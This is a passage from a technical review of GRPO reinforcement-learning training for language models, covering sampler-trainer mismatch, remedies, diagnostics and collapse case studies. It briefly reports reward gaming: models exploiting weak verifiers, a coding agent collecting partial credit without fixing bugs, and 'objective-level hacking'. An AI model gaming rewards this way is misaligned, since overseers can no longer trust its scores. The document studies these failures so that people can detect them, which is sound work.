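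When the model writes a limited number of answers, rewarding the correct ones also reduces the probability of correct answers it didn't write. In Zhu and colleagues' method, this happens even when all eight answers to a question are correct, because every correct answer gets the same reward. WAPO makes no update on those questions. Zhu and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against repeatedly rewarding solved questions than against learning from correct answers in general. WAPO also outperformed their method for training on correct answers in a direct comparison on SmolLM3-3B.

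The strength of the penalty on unlikely tokens may matter too. In the loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse, each token's gradient is multiplied by the token's probability, so a wrong token with a probability of 0.01 is penalized about a hundredth as strongly as it would be on GRPO's first update. Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis carries over to GRPO, but GRPO penalizes unlikely tokens far more strongly, and those penalties led to low-entropy collapse in YSS and colleagues' experiments.

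The tasks and starting models also differ. Zhu and colleagues and Mu and colleagues used models with strong mathematical training on problems that require no tools. Moving probability to the model's other likely choices works well if those choices are good. In the search experiments, unfamiliar documents made the model less certain, and correct and wrong answers often began with the same search. The starting model cannot fully explain the difference in results, though, because WAPO's largest gain over a stable baseline on OTT-QA came with Qwen3-4B, a model for which Zhu and colleagues found penalties effective.

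Training length may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In YSS and colleagues' experiment, training on wrong answers looked successful until it collapsed, so a shorter run would have supported the opposite conclusion. No study has varied training length, task and loss separately.

Work from 2026 also suggests that the best balance between rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones depends on the question. Gan and colleagues improved results by doubling the advantages of correct answers on hard questions, whereas Zhu and colleagues reduced the weight of all correct answers to a tenth. Both approaches can be right if correct answers to hard questions contain unlikely tokens. Rewarding those tokens makes the model's outputs more varied, while rewarding familiar answers to easy questions makes them less varied.

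*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random mistakes. It trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then uses them as negative examples. These answers resemble the ones that held back the likelihood of correct answers in the single-update experiments on lazy likelihood displacement. A near miss shows precisely where a solution fails, but most of its steps are correct, and penalizing the answer penalizes those steps too.

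## When the model that samples differs from the model that trains

Importance ratios are correct only if they use the probability each token had when the model sampled it. In practice, an inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers quickly, and a separate trainer such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two give slightly different probabilities for the same text. The difference grows when the answers come from an older version of the model, and mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to it.

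### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Both programs round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. In bfloat16 (BF16), the 16-bit number format that most developers use for training, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and so does adding another 0.003. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Engines and trainers group their sums differently, and the grouping can change with the number of answers in a batch.

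The effect is tiny for most tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on an answer that Qwen3-8B wrote to an AIME problem. Their probabilities nearly agreed at most tokens, but at one token the engine's most likely choice was "that", while the trainer's was a colon and a line break. In a training run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1, meaning the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

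Large gaps between the two models' log-probabilities tend to occur at unlikely tokens. If rounding changes each logit by at most $\varepsilon$, the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ changes by at most about $2\varepsilon(1-p)$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, this bound is 0.001 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.099 for one with probability 0.01. *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the bound scales with $1-p$ and proposes pruning the least likely tokens from the vocabulary.

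### How small gaps add up

Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by 0.001 at every token, always in the same direction. Over 10,000 tokens the gaps add up to 10, so the programs' probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the gaps had random signs, they would mostly cancel, typically leaving a sum of around 0.1, and the probabilities would differ by a factor of about 1.1.

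Real gaps are biased in one direction, because the engine samples a token more often than the trainer would if it gives that token a higher probability. Averaged over sampled tokens, the engine's log-probability is therefore higher than the trainer's, and the average gap is the KL divergence between their distributions. If that divergence is 0.001 per token, a typical 10,000-token answer is about 22,000 times less likely under the trainer than under the engine.

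This makes training off-policy even if each batch is used for only one update. Write $\mu_{old}$ for the engine's policy when it sampled the answers, $\pi_{old}$ for the trainer's policy with the same weights, and $\pi_\theta$ for the trainer's current policy. Lu (2025), in *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a summary of research on the problem, splits the full ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{old}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{old}}{\mu_{old}}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{old}}}_{\text{updates since sampling}}.$$

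If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.20, the trainer gave it 0.24, and later updates raised the trainer's probability to 0.30, the full ratio is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. This combines a factor of 1.2 from the mismatch with a factor of 1.25 from the updates. Many GRPO implementations recompute the old probability with the trainer, so their ratio includes only the 1.25. On the first update, their ratio is exactly 1 even though the answers came from a different policy. The usual argument for baselines also fails, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the trainer's own samples but not over the engine's.

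### Collapsed runs and their warning signs

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes four GRPO runs at ByteDance that collapsed. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems by calling tools over several turns, with 16 answers to each of 64 questions per step. After a period of stable learning, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) exploded, and the usual fixes didn't help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so reusing old answers could not explain the failure, and the team began to suspect the difference between the sampling engine and the trainer.

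Lu lists four signals to watch:

- the KL divergence between engine and trainer, which often spikes before a collapse
- the trainer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it finds the engine's answers
- the gradient norm
- entropy, which starts to fluctuate abnormally

The divergence also depends on the hardware. Lu gives typical values of 0.0005 to 0.001 on Nvidia's H20 GPUs, 0.001 to 0.01 on the L20 and 0.01 to 1 on the A100. A run that collapsed on L20s could stabilize immediately when resumed from a checkpoint on H20s. These ranges are rough, and Liu, Li and colleagues have since corrected some of the figure readings in their post.

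Tool use probably makes the mismatch worse. Text from a tool is often unlike the model's training data, so the model samples less likely tokens after it, and the sampler's and trainer's probabilities differ most on those tokens. The search agents that went into a "death spiral" also became less confident before their gradients exploded, so numerical mismatch may have contributed to those collapses.

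### Training without any mismatch

Collapses like these don't prove that the mismatch caused them, because a growing gap could also be a symptom of something else. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides the best test so far. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs.

A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, trained using REINFORCE with one update per batch, improved for 280 steps when vLLM generated its samples and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

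GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B gave a similar result. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and old probabilities recomputed by the trainer, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665. During the first decline, the KL divergence between the trainer's current and old policies barely changed, so a team monitoring only that number would have missed the problem.

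Taking the old probabilities from vLLM corrects the ratio, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4, probably because the optimizer still changes the trainer's probabilities while vLLM samples the next answers from its own. In the first 10 steps of a test on GSM8K, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

The result held with other random seeds and with a Llama model, so it is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause collapse. However, all these experiments used mathematics problems, and none involved tools.

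### Why the gap can grow during training

The gap between the two programs' probabilities often changes during a run, even though their rounding rules don't. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the gap stayed bounded in stable runs and grew before every collapse they observed. Near the end of a collapsing run, two programs with the same weights could give the same token probabilities close to 1 and close to 0.

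This may happen partly because the policy becomes more certain. As one token's probability approaches 1, every other token becomes rare, and rare tokens have the largest gaps. In a small experiment, Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) measured gaps about 50 times as large for rare tokens as for common ones.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Precision*, emphasize the optimizer more. They found that the mismatch and the gradient noise rose together. The 2026 paper version argues that the size of the mismatch depends on the weights training has reached, and that smaller updates keep it down. It therefore proposes a schedule that lowers the learning rate. This is simple to try, but smaller updates also slow policy drift in general, so a run that becomes stable this way does not show that mismatch was the original problem.

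### Stale answers in asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate answers while others update the model, and neither group waits for the other. If generating an answer takes as long as eight updates, the answer is at least eight updates old when training uses it, so long answers are usually the most out of date. This difference between the old and new policies comes from learning and would exist even if the sampling and training programs computed probabilities exactly.

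How much delay training can tolerate depends on what else limits the updates. Shah and colleagues' runs with delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps were unstable without a KL penalty and stable with a small one. Tian and colleagues made 1,024 updates per batch, where 4 is common, so the last update relied on answers that were 1,023 updates old. Their rule for dropping wrong answers that had drifted kept training stable, and generation time fell by a factor of 1.82 on average.

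Tian and colleagues alternated between generating and training, so each batch started fresh and was about 500 updates old on average. Their results therefore don't show that an asynchronous system can safely run 1,000 updates behind. The number of updates is also a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, which depends on the learning rate and the batch size. A more direct warning sign in their runs was the average importance ratio of tokens in wrong answers, which fell sharply before collapse but stayed close to 1 when training was stable.

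Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, argue that the importance weights used to correct for delay can themselves add so much variance that they destabilize training and speed up entropy collapse.

### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, small rounding differences can have large effects because the router sends each token to the experts with the highest scores. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.301 and 0.300, and only one place is left. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.002, the token goes to the other expert, whose weights may be quite different. The change affects all later layers and can also affect later tokens, which attend to this one.

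Lu reports that the KAT-Coder team measured an average gap between engine and trainer of about 0.002 in a dense model, where every token uses all the weights, and 0.008 in a mixture-of-experts model. The engine's results also varied when it processed the same text repeatedly, with a variance about 100 times as large in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense model.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, ask why the gap keeps growing in such models. Let $X$ be a token's term in the GRPO objective. Sampling from the engine instead of the trainer changes the expected value of $X$ to

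$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[X]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[X\,\frac{\mu}{\pi}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X]+\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(X,\frac{\mu}{\pi}\right),$$

because $\mu/\pi$ averages to 1 over samples from $\pi$. The last term rewards a correlation between a token's contribution to the objective and the disagreement between the two programs. The optimizer can therefore raise the objective by changing that disagreement, without improving the answers. Dong and colleagues call this "objective-level hacking".

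In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B with four updates per batch, reweighting tokens to correct the bias slowed the growth of the gap and the fall in entropy, and improved validation scores, but the gap still grew. With the upper clipping limit lowered from 1.28 to 1.24 and 1.20, more tokens lost their gradient and the gap grew faster. With GSPO, which clips whole answers, the gap did not grow abnormally.

The clipping result is surprising because clipping is supposed to stabilize training. Dong and colleagues apply the same argument, that dropping selected tokens also changes the objective. But tighter upper limits also reduce entropy, and a more certain policy has more rare tokens with large gaps. The experiment shows that the clipping limit affects the gap, but it doesn't separate these two explanations.

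Routing replay addresses the cause more directly. The engine records which experts processed each token, and the trainer sends the token to the same ones. R3 does this, and according to Lu, so does DeepSeek-V3.2. Replay removes the jumps caused by different experts but leaves the ordinary rounding differences. It also makes the trainer use experts that its own router might no longer choose after several updates. The KAT-Coder team objects that in large agent systems, replay is hard to combine with caching, which lets engines avoid reprocessing the start of a conversation.

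The team instead runs each answer through the engine eight times and averages the probabilities. On a model with 235 billion parameters, training runs that used two common ways of obtaining the old probabilities crashed after 60 to 80 steps, while the run that used averaging kept improving. Averaging also shortened training by 10 to 20%, because the trainer no longer had to recompute old probabilities and the extra engine passes could overlap with sampling.

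### Reweighting and discarding answers

The remedies for mismatch either correct for it after sampling or prevent it:

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | Weights tokens by the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, up to a cap | An extra pass through the model |
| Masking | Drops tokens or answers on which the programs disagree too much | Lost data and a threshold to tune |
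| Routing replay | Makes the trainer use the engine's experts | Storing routes, harder caching |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Makes rounding errors smaller in both programs | A narrow range of values |
| Identical kernels | Makes both programs do the same arithmetic in the same order | Slower training |

Truncated importance sampling comes from *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It multiplies each token's GRPO gradient by

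$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{old}}{\mu_{old}},\,C\right).$$

If the engine assigned a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer assigned it 0.05, a cap $C$ of 3 reduces the token's weight from 5 to 3. Qi, Liu and colleagues estimate that the extra pass makes up about a quarter of the trainer's computation.

Liu, Li and colleagues instead compute one ratio for the whole answer and discard the answer if that ratio is above the cap. This ratio accounts for how differently the two programs weight the path to each point in the answer, which a token's own ratio leaves out. But it also slows learning. If the average divergence is 0.001 per token, the ratio for a typical 10,000-token answer is about 1/22,000, so the answer stays in the batch but contributes almost nothing. Li and Liu (2025) describe this as a choice between bias, which pushes the model toward the wrong solution, and variance, which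 can halt learning.

Qi, Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,460 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 20 to 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve all the problems sometimes, a sound algorithm should get close to 100%. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training libraries:

| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
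|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed later |
| GRPO with masking of whole answers | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

Combining the two kinds of correction may work better than either alone. In the VeXact experiments, training with both truncated token weights and rejection of whole answers closely tracked the run without mismatch. Rejection worked better when it was based only on the gap between engine and trainer and excluded later updates. However, the VeXact team could compare its settings with a mismatch-free run, which most developers don't have.

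IcePop, a method from the Ring-1T developers, drops individual tokens when the ratio between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities falls outside a range such as 0.5 to 5. It keeps the rest of the answer, which is useful when a difference in expert routing has changed the probabilities of only a few tokens. But a fixed range mostly removes unlikely tokens, and the model must train on some of those to keep its answers varied.

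### DeepSeek-V3.2's masking

DeepSeek-V3.2 drops an answer only if its advantage is negative and it has also drifted too far, which means that

$$\frac{1}{\lvert o\rvert}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{old}(o_t)}{\pi_\theta(o_t)}>\delta.$$

Dividing by the length $\lvert o\rvert$ keeps the rule from discarding long answers just for having more tokens. SWIFT's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for a training library, describes a version that takes $\pi_{old}$ from the inference engine where possible, so the rule covers both delay and numerical mismatch. DeepSeek keeps correct answers however far they have drifted, reasoning that they still push the model in a useful direction.

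Tian and colleagues also found that drifted wrong answers were the dangerous ones, but their rule checks for a single extreme token, which DeepSeek's average can miss. If one token in a 10,000-token answer becomes 10,000 times less likely, the average rises by only 0.0009. DeepSeek's rule is therefore better at detecting drift that affects much of an answer.

DeepSeek also corrects a mismatch caused by top-p sampling, in which the engine excludes the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.95, a token with probability 0.50 rises to 0.53. The trainer normally computes 0.50, so DeepSeek saves the list of excluded tokens and applies it in training too. Together with preserved routing and the corrected KL estimate, this covers most known sources of mismatch, but nobody has reported how much each measure contributes.

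### Changing the number format

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits. BF16 can represent a much wider range of values, while FP16 is eight times as precise. The next number after 1 that FP16 can represent is 1.00098. Qi, Liu and colleagues argue that the wide range is useful in pretraining, but that by the time of reinforcement learning the model's values have settled and precision matters more.

Switching both programs from BF16 to FP16 reduced the mismatch over whole answers by a factor of about 24. Training also became more stable for a 14-billion-parameter dense model, a mixture-of-experts model and a Llama-based model, and when using LoRA. With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Some published comparisons between GRPO variants may therefore measure how well each one tolerates BF16 rounding. This fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that higher precision in the last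 layer greatly helped GRPO- and DAPO-style losses.

FP16 rounds very small gradients to zero, so trainers multiply the loss by a large number and divide the gradients by it afterwards. Its largest value is about 65,500, and Qi, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overflow could be a problem for extremely large models. BF16 training also became stable when only the engine used 32-bit numbers, but generation was then almost three times slower.

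Hugging Face's reply agrees that FP16 works but explains the failure differently. Its team trained Qwen3-0.6B to write the shortest possible answers and found that raising precision in the trainer alone made things worse. Training succeeded when the trainer and the engine both used BF16 arithmetic, with the trainer storing its weights in 32 bits, but failed when the trainer used 32-bit numbers and the engine used BF16.

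The mismatch prevented learning by causing too many tokens to be clipped. If rounding alone gives a token a ratio of 1.28 and its advantage is positive, GRPO removes its gradient, as if training had already raised the token's probability too far. At the third step, GRPO clipped 13.5% of tokens when the formats were mismatched and 1.0% when they matched. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 10, which practically turns clipping off, restored learning even though the mismatch remained.

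This explanation of that experiment is convincing, but the model in it never starts learning, whereas Qi, Liu and colleagues studied models that learn and then collapse. The task also took only about 100 steps, too few to show whether matched BF16 would stay stable. Turning clipping off would be risky in longer runs that make several updates per batch.

### Making the arithmetic identical

The most thorough remedy is to have the sampler and trainer use the same kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation, and fix the order of additions in every sum. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated this with Qwen3 1.7B. The divergence was exactly zero throughout, and the reward over 100 steps was higher than with different kernels. According to Lu, this approach made the system about 2.4 times slower.

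The overhead of aligning the two programs has since fallen. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) aligned them for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with 25% overhead on eight H100 GPUs. The test ran for only 50 steps, enough to measure speed but not long-term stability. Identical kernels also don't help with stale answers, so an asynchronous system still needs some limit on drift.

Preventing the mismatch also helps after training, which reweighting can't do. Users get answers from an inference engine, where a policy that is optimal in the trainer may not be optimal. On AIME 2024, masking in BF16 scored 34% and FP16 scored 39%, and Qi, Liu and colleagues suspect that this effect explains part of the difference. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that training should improve the engine's policy rather than the trainer's.

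### What researchers disagree about

Researchers have recently come to broad agreement that mismatch is a major cause of collapse. Liang and colleagues call it "one vital cause", and the VeXact results support them. They disagree about what turns a small numerical error into a failed run. Qi, Liu and colleagues blame BF16 rounding, Hugging Face blames clipping, and Dong and colleagues blame biases in the objective. Zhang, Li and colleagues blame noisy updates, and the KAT-Coder team blames random variation in the engine.

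Several of these explanations can be true at once. Rounding creates the initial gap, and the objective or the size of the updates may determine whether it grows. VeXact removes that initial gap, so its success is consistent with all of the explanations. The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy. If large updates are the cause, a run with identical kernels should still fail at a high enough learning rate, but nobody has yet reported that experiment.

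## Diagnosing a run that stalls or degrades

A failing run seldom produces an error message. The loss keeps changing and the GPUs stay busy, although the model may have stopped learning hours earlier. Developers therefore need to log several signals from the first step. Normal values differ so much between models and tasks that a reading is hard to interpret without earlier readings from the same run.

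### Reward, accuracy and silent groups

The average training reward measures how often the verifier accepts the model's answers, not whether those answers are right or whether the model has improved on new questions. *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy in ByteDance's experiments. Verma describes a run in which the training score held at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Accuracy on held-out questions is a better guide, but it requires extra sampling and is noisy if the test set is small.

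An average reward of 0.5 doesn't show whether the model is still learning. A group gives no learning signal when all its answers receive the same reward. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each question, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. If it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, it happens in every group, and learning has stopped. Logging the share of groups with identical rewards distinguishes the two cases. Counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately shows whether the questions are too easy or too hard.

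Recipes that discard groups whose answers all receive the same reward should log the average reward before filtering. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly. With groups of eight, only about 85% of the answers in the remaining groups are correct, so a reward logged after filtering would understate the model's accuracy.

### Entropy, length and number of turns

Entropy measures how varied the model's choices are, but not whether the variety is useful. It normally falls as the model learns, so low entropy alone is a poor reason to stop a run. Verma's rule for ending low-entropy runs stopped a mixture-of-experts run whose held-out accuracy was still rising. After Verma resumed it, the run gained accuracy faster than the alternatives. Very high entropy is easier to interpret because the answers often contain visible gibberish or repetition.

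Answer length is just as ambiguous. ByteDance saw length level off or fall for long periods of training, so it judged length together with validation accuracy. Logging the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately also helps, as does logging the share of answers that reach the token limit. If that share jumps, the reward can fall even though the model reasons as well as before.

For agents, the number of turns can give an early warning. In a series of Verma's search-agent runs, the model began taking erratic numbers of turns about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint when the turn count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, but calls this a rule of thumb. Behavior doesn't always change first, since Deng and colleagues' search agents collapsed with hardly any change in answer length or in the share of valid searches.

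### Signals from the update

The clipped fraction is the share of tokens that clipping removes from the update. A high value isn't necessarily harmful, since GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO and learned faster. The fraction is most informative on the first update from each batch, when it should be zero. If the old probabilities come from the sampler, any clipping on that update means the sampler and trainer are computing different probabilities for the same tokens.

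Verma measured such a gap between the sampler and the trainer after compressing the sampler's weights to 4 bits. The text could still look normal, but 18.6% of tokens had ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Verma says the trainer clips all of these tokens, but GRPO drops only those whose ratio has moved in the direction of their advantage. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, the clipped fraction doesn't reflect this gap, so developers need to log the gap separately, including its largest values.

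A spike in the gradient norm can mean that a few tokens or answers dominate the update, but finding them requires a saved copy of the batch. KL divergence from the reference model measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. A low value may only mean that the reference was recently reset.

### From symptom to first check

| Symptom | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
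| Reward stays at zero | Truncated answers, failed answer extraction, problems too hard | Read some rollouts and grade them by hand |
| Reward levels off and most groups are silent | Questions too easy or too hard | Success rate on each question |
| Reward rises but held-out accuracy doesn't | Exploited verifier, overfitting, different prompt format in evaluation | Rollouts with the highest rewards |
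| Groups have mixed rewards but the model doesn't improve | Sampler still has old weights, loss covers the wrong tokens | Sampler's probabilities before and after an update |
| Entropy falls and answers become alike | Repeated reward for likely tokens | Held-out accuracy and silent groups |
| Entropy rises and text becomes incoherent | Entropy bonus, penalties on wrong answers, sampler-trainer gap | Size of the bonus, then the gap |
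| Answers grow but accuracy doesn't | Averaging rule, repetition | Lengths of correct and wrong answers |
| Answers suddenly shrink | Reward for brevity, noisy updates | Reward by answer length, then batch size |
| Gradient norm and KL spike | Extreme ratios, old answers, sampler-trainer gap | Tokens with the largest ratios |

One fault can produce several of these symptoms, so the order of the checks matters. The checks below start with those that need no further training. Changing the algorithm before running them can hide the fault. For example, a lower learning rate may only make the model exploit a weak verifier more slowly.

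1. Run the verifier on answers known to be right or wrong, including some in unusual formats. Make a missing score stop the run, because a trainer may count it as zero without warning.
2. Read the rollouts with the highest rewards, the lowest rewards and the most tokens.
3. Measure how often the current model solves each training question, and replace questions that it always or never solves.
4. Check that training and evaluation use the same prompt format, and that the loss covers only text the model wrote. One bug in Verma's list made the loss include padding after unfinished answers.
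5. Compare the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for the same text, before and after an update. Another bug left the sampler with old weights, so the reward never moved and no error appeared.
6. Only then change the algorithm or its settings, one at a time.

### How ByteDance went from 30 to 50 on AIME

ByteDance's first GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B scored 30 on AIME 2024, although DeepSeek had reached 47 with reinforcement learning on the same base model. ByteDance found three main problems: entropy collapse, noisy rewards and unstable training. It then added five changes, keeping each one as it added the next:

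| Setup | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + Leaving truncated answers out of the loss | 36 | +6 |
| + Clip-higher | 38 | +2 |
| + Soft penalty near the length limit | 41 | +3 |
| + Averaging over all tokens | 42 | +1 |
| + Dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | +8 |

The full recipe scored higher than DeepSeek's with half as many training steps. The first gain came from no longer penalizing unfinished answers, which supports checking the reward before checking the algorithm.

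Each gain in the last column depends on the changes already in place, so the column does not measure what each change is worth separately. If two changes fix the same problem, for example, each might add 6 points alone but only 7 together. The column would then show 6 points for whichever was added first and 1 for the other. The two changes that deal with overlong answers may overlap in this way.

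One change can also make another more effective. Dynamic sampling needs groups with both correct and wrong answers, and clip-higher makes answers more varied, so some of the last 8 points may depend on clip-higher. The five changes can be added in 120 orders, and *DAPO* reports one. Testing every combination would take 32 runs.

Removing one change at a time from the finished recipe shows how much the recipe depends on each part, but the losses don't add up to the total gain. When ByteDance did this with VAPO, removing each of five components separately produced losses totaling 102 points, although VAPO scored only 55 points above ordinary PPO.

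*DAPO*'s step-by-step results are good evidence that the changes together greatly improved on ByteDance's own baseline, but much weaker evidence that plain GRPO cannot score above 30. DeepSeek's run scored 17 points higher, and ByteDance suspects that DeepSeek's report left out details needed to reproduce it. *DAPO* also gives only one score per setup, so chance alone could explain the one-point gain from token averaging.

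### Five runs of a search agent

Verma's case histories come from runs on one to eight GPUs, often with one random seed per setup. They are useful for recognizing failures but are weak evidence about which fix works best.

In one series of runs, Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and varied how entropy was controlled. The first run had no control, and entropy collapsed. The second added a large entropy bonus, which turned the model's output into noise. The third used a smaller bonus, and Verma describes the result as a slower explosion in one place and a return of the collapse in another. The fourth used clip-higher, which delayed the fall in entropy. The fifth added Clip-Cov, and entropy then declined only slowly.

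The fourth run looked healthy for a few hundred steps and would have looked like a success in a shorter test. Verma judged the fifth run too early, at first recording that entropy had settled when it was still falling. Testing a fix therefore requires training well past the point where earlier runs failed.

Clip-Cov probably helped, but one of Verma's summaries lists it together with a new reward that ties credit for good searching to a correct answer, so the reward may explain part of the improvement. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one question-answering dataset and 5.6 on another. Each dataset had about 36 test questions, so these gains amount to three more correct answers on the first and two more on the second.

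The entropy values also show why a fixed alarm level is risky. The first run started at 0.188, far below the 0.64 that the fifth run had reached by step 750.

### A coding agent that became stable but did not learn

In the second series, Verma trained Qwen3-14B to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. The model ran commands in an isolated environment, and at first it earned a reward only if the project's tests passed.

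| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Plain GRPO | Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens |
| SW2 | Clip-Cov and a KL penalty | Entropy oscillated, but the run survived |
| SW3 | Stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty, new learning rate | Entropy was stable, but reward declined |
| SW4 | Per-answer averaging, partial credit | First stable reward, then early overfitting |
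| SW5 | 280 to 300 tasks, constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18 to 22 |
| SW6 | Lower and gradually falling learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, KL coefficient of 0.01, at most 10 turns | Stable to step 146, but solved no new kinds of bugs |

Between step 16 and step 146 of the last run, the average reward fell from 0.196 to 0.181. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The highest reward was about 0.37, so those rollouts contributed at most 0.02 to the average, and about nine tenths of the reward came from attempts that passed no test. The model could earn partial credit for running commands and changing the code, among other things, without fixing anything. This would have been hard to see if Verma had logged only the total reward.

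Every run after the first in Verma's series changed at least two things, although Verma presents the series as a model of changing one at a time, so some of the explanations are uncertain. For example, Verma credits per-answer averaging with removing a length bias in SW4, but according to the analysis behind Dr. GRPO, per-answer averaging is a source of such bias. SW4 also introduced partial credit, which could by itself explain the more stable reward.

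Verma concludes that the model solved too few of these bugs for reinforcement learning to improve it. This fits the data, but the small number of tasks and the poorly targeted partial credit could also have prevented learning. Verma proposes distillation instead, in which a stronger teacher model guides the student at every token. Verma tested this only on GSM8K, where the student was already nearly as good as its teacher, so the book doesn't show that distillation would have worked for the coding agent.

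### Two collapses from papers that propose rival methods

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With GRPO, the reward began to improve around step 100 and levelled off near 0.4. The gradient norm spiked above 400 around step 190, and KL divergence from the reference passed 10 after step 200. The clipped fraction reached 30%.

If a KL value of 10 is an average per token, it could mean that the model typically chose tokens it considered about 22,000 times as likely as the reference did. But with GRPO's usual K3 estimate, a few extreme tokens can produce the same average. One token in 10,000 is enough if the model gives it a hundred-thousandth of the probability that the reference does. Logging the largest per-token values alongside the average would distinguish widespread drift from a few outliers.

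Shi and colleagues blame failed attempts for overwhelming the successful ones, and their method gives successes more weight. They calculate the smallest weight that would let successes dominate as

$$\alpha_{\min}=\frac{(1-p)\,\lvert\bar A^-\rvert}{p\,\bar A^+},$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts with positive advantages, and $\bar A^+$ and $\bar A^-$ are the average positive and negative advantages. They estimate that this can be as high as 3. But GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the result is always 1. The calculation therefore doesn't explain the collapse.

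Their experiments further support the idea. When the sampler received new weights only every 10 steps, GRPO collapsed after peaking at 0.389, while GRPO with extra weight on successes scored 0.778. However, plain GRPO scored 0.742 with new weights every 20 steps, when its training data was even older, so whether a single run collapses may depend partly on chance. The published curves may come from the run that peaked at 0.389, since GRPO scored 0.720 on the smallest model and higher on the larger ones in the main results.

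The second case is a run in which answers suddenly became shorter. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RPO*, trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for four passes over 7,000 questions. With a batch size of 18, GRPO's answer length collapsed around iteration 200. With a batch size of 576, accuracy did not fall:

| Model | Before training | GRPO, batch of 18 | GRPO, batch of 576 |
|---|---|---|---|
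| 1.5 billion parameters | 43.4 | 34.8 | 49.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.6 |

Yi and colleagues present this as a weakness of GRPO over many iterations. Their method, which starts new rollouts from saved parts of earlier answers, kept answer length stable with the small batch. But the comparison between batch sizes suggests a simpler explanation. The smaller batch makes each update noisier and produces 32 times as many updates from the same data.

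Repeated questions are an unlikely cause, because after 200 batches of 18 the run had used at most 3,600 questions and was still on its first pass through the data. A developer who sees this curve could first try a larger batch or a lower learning rate.

Both teams had a reason to highlight GRPO's failures, and neither shows that its GRPO baseline was tuned as much as the new method. Yi and colleagues also ran the small-batch comparison only once. The curves are still useful examples of what collapse looks like, even if the proposed explanations are wrong.

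### What to do after a collapse

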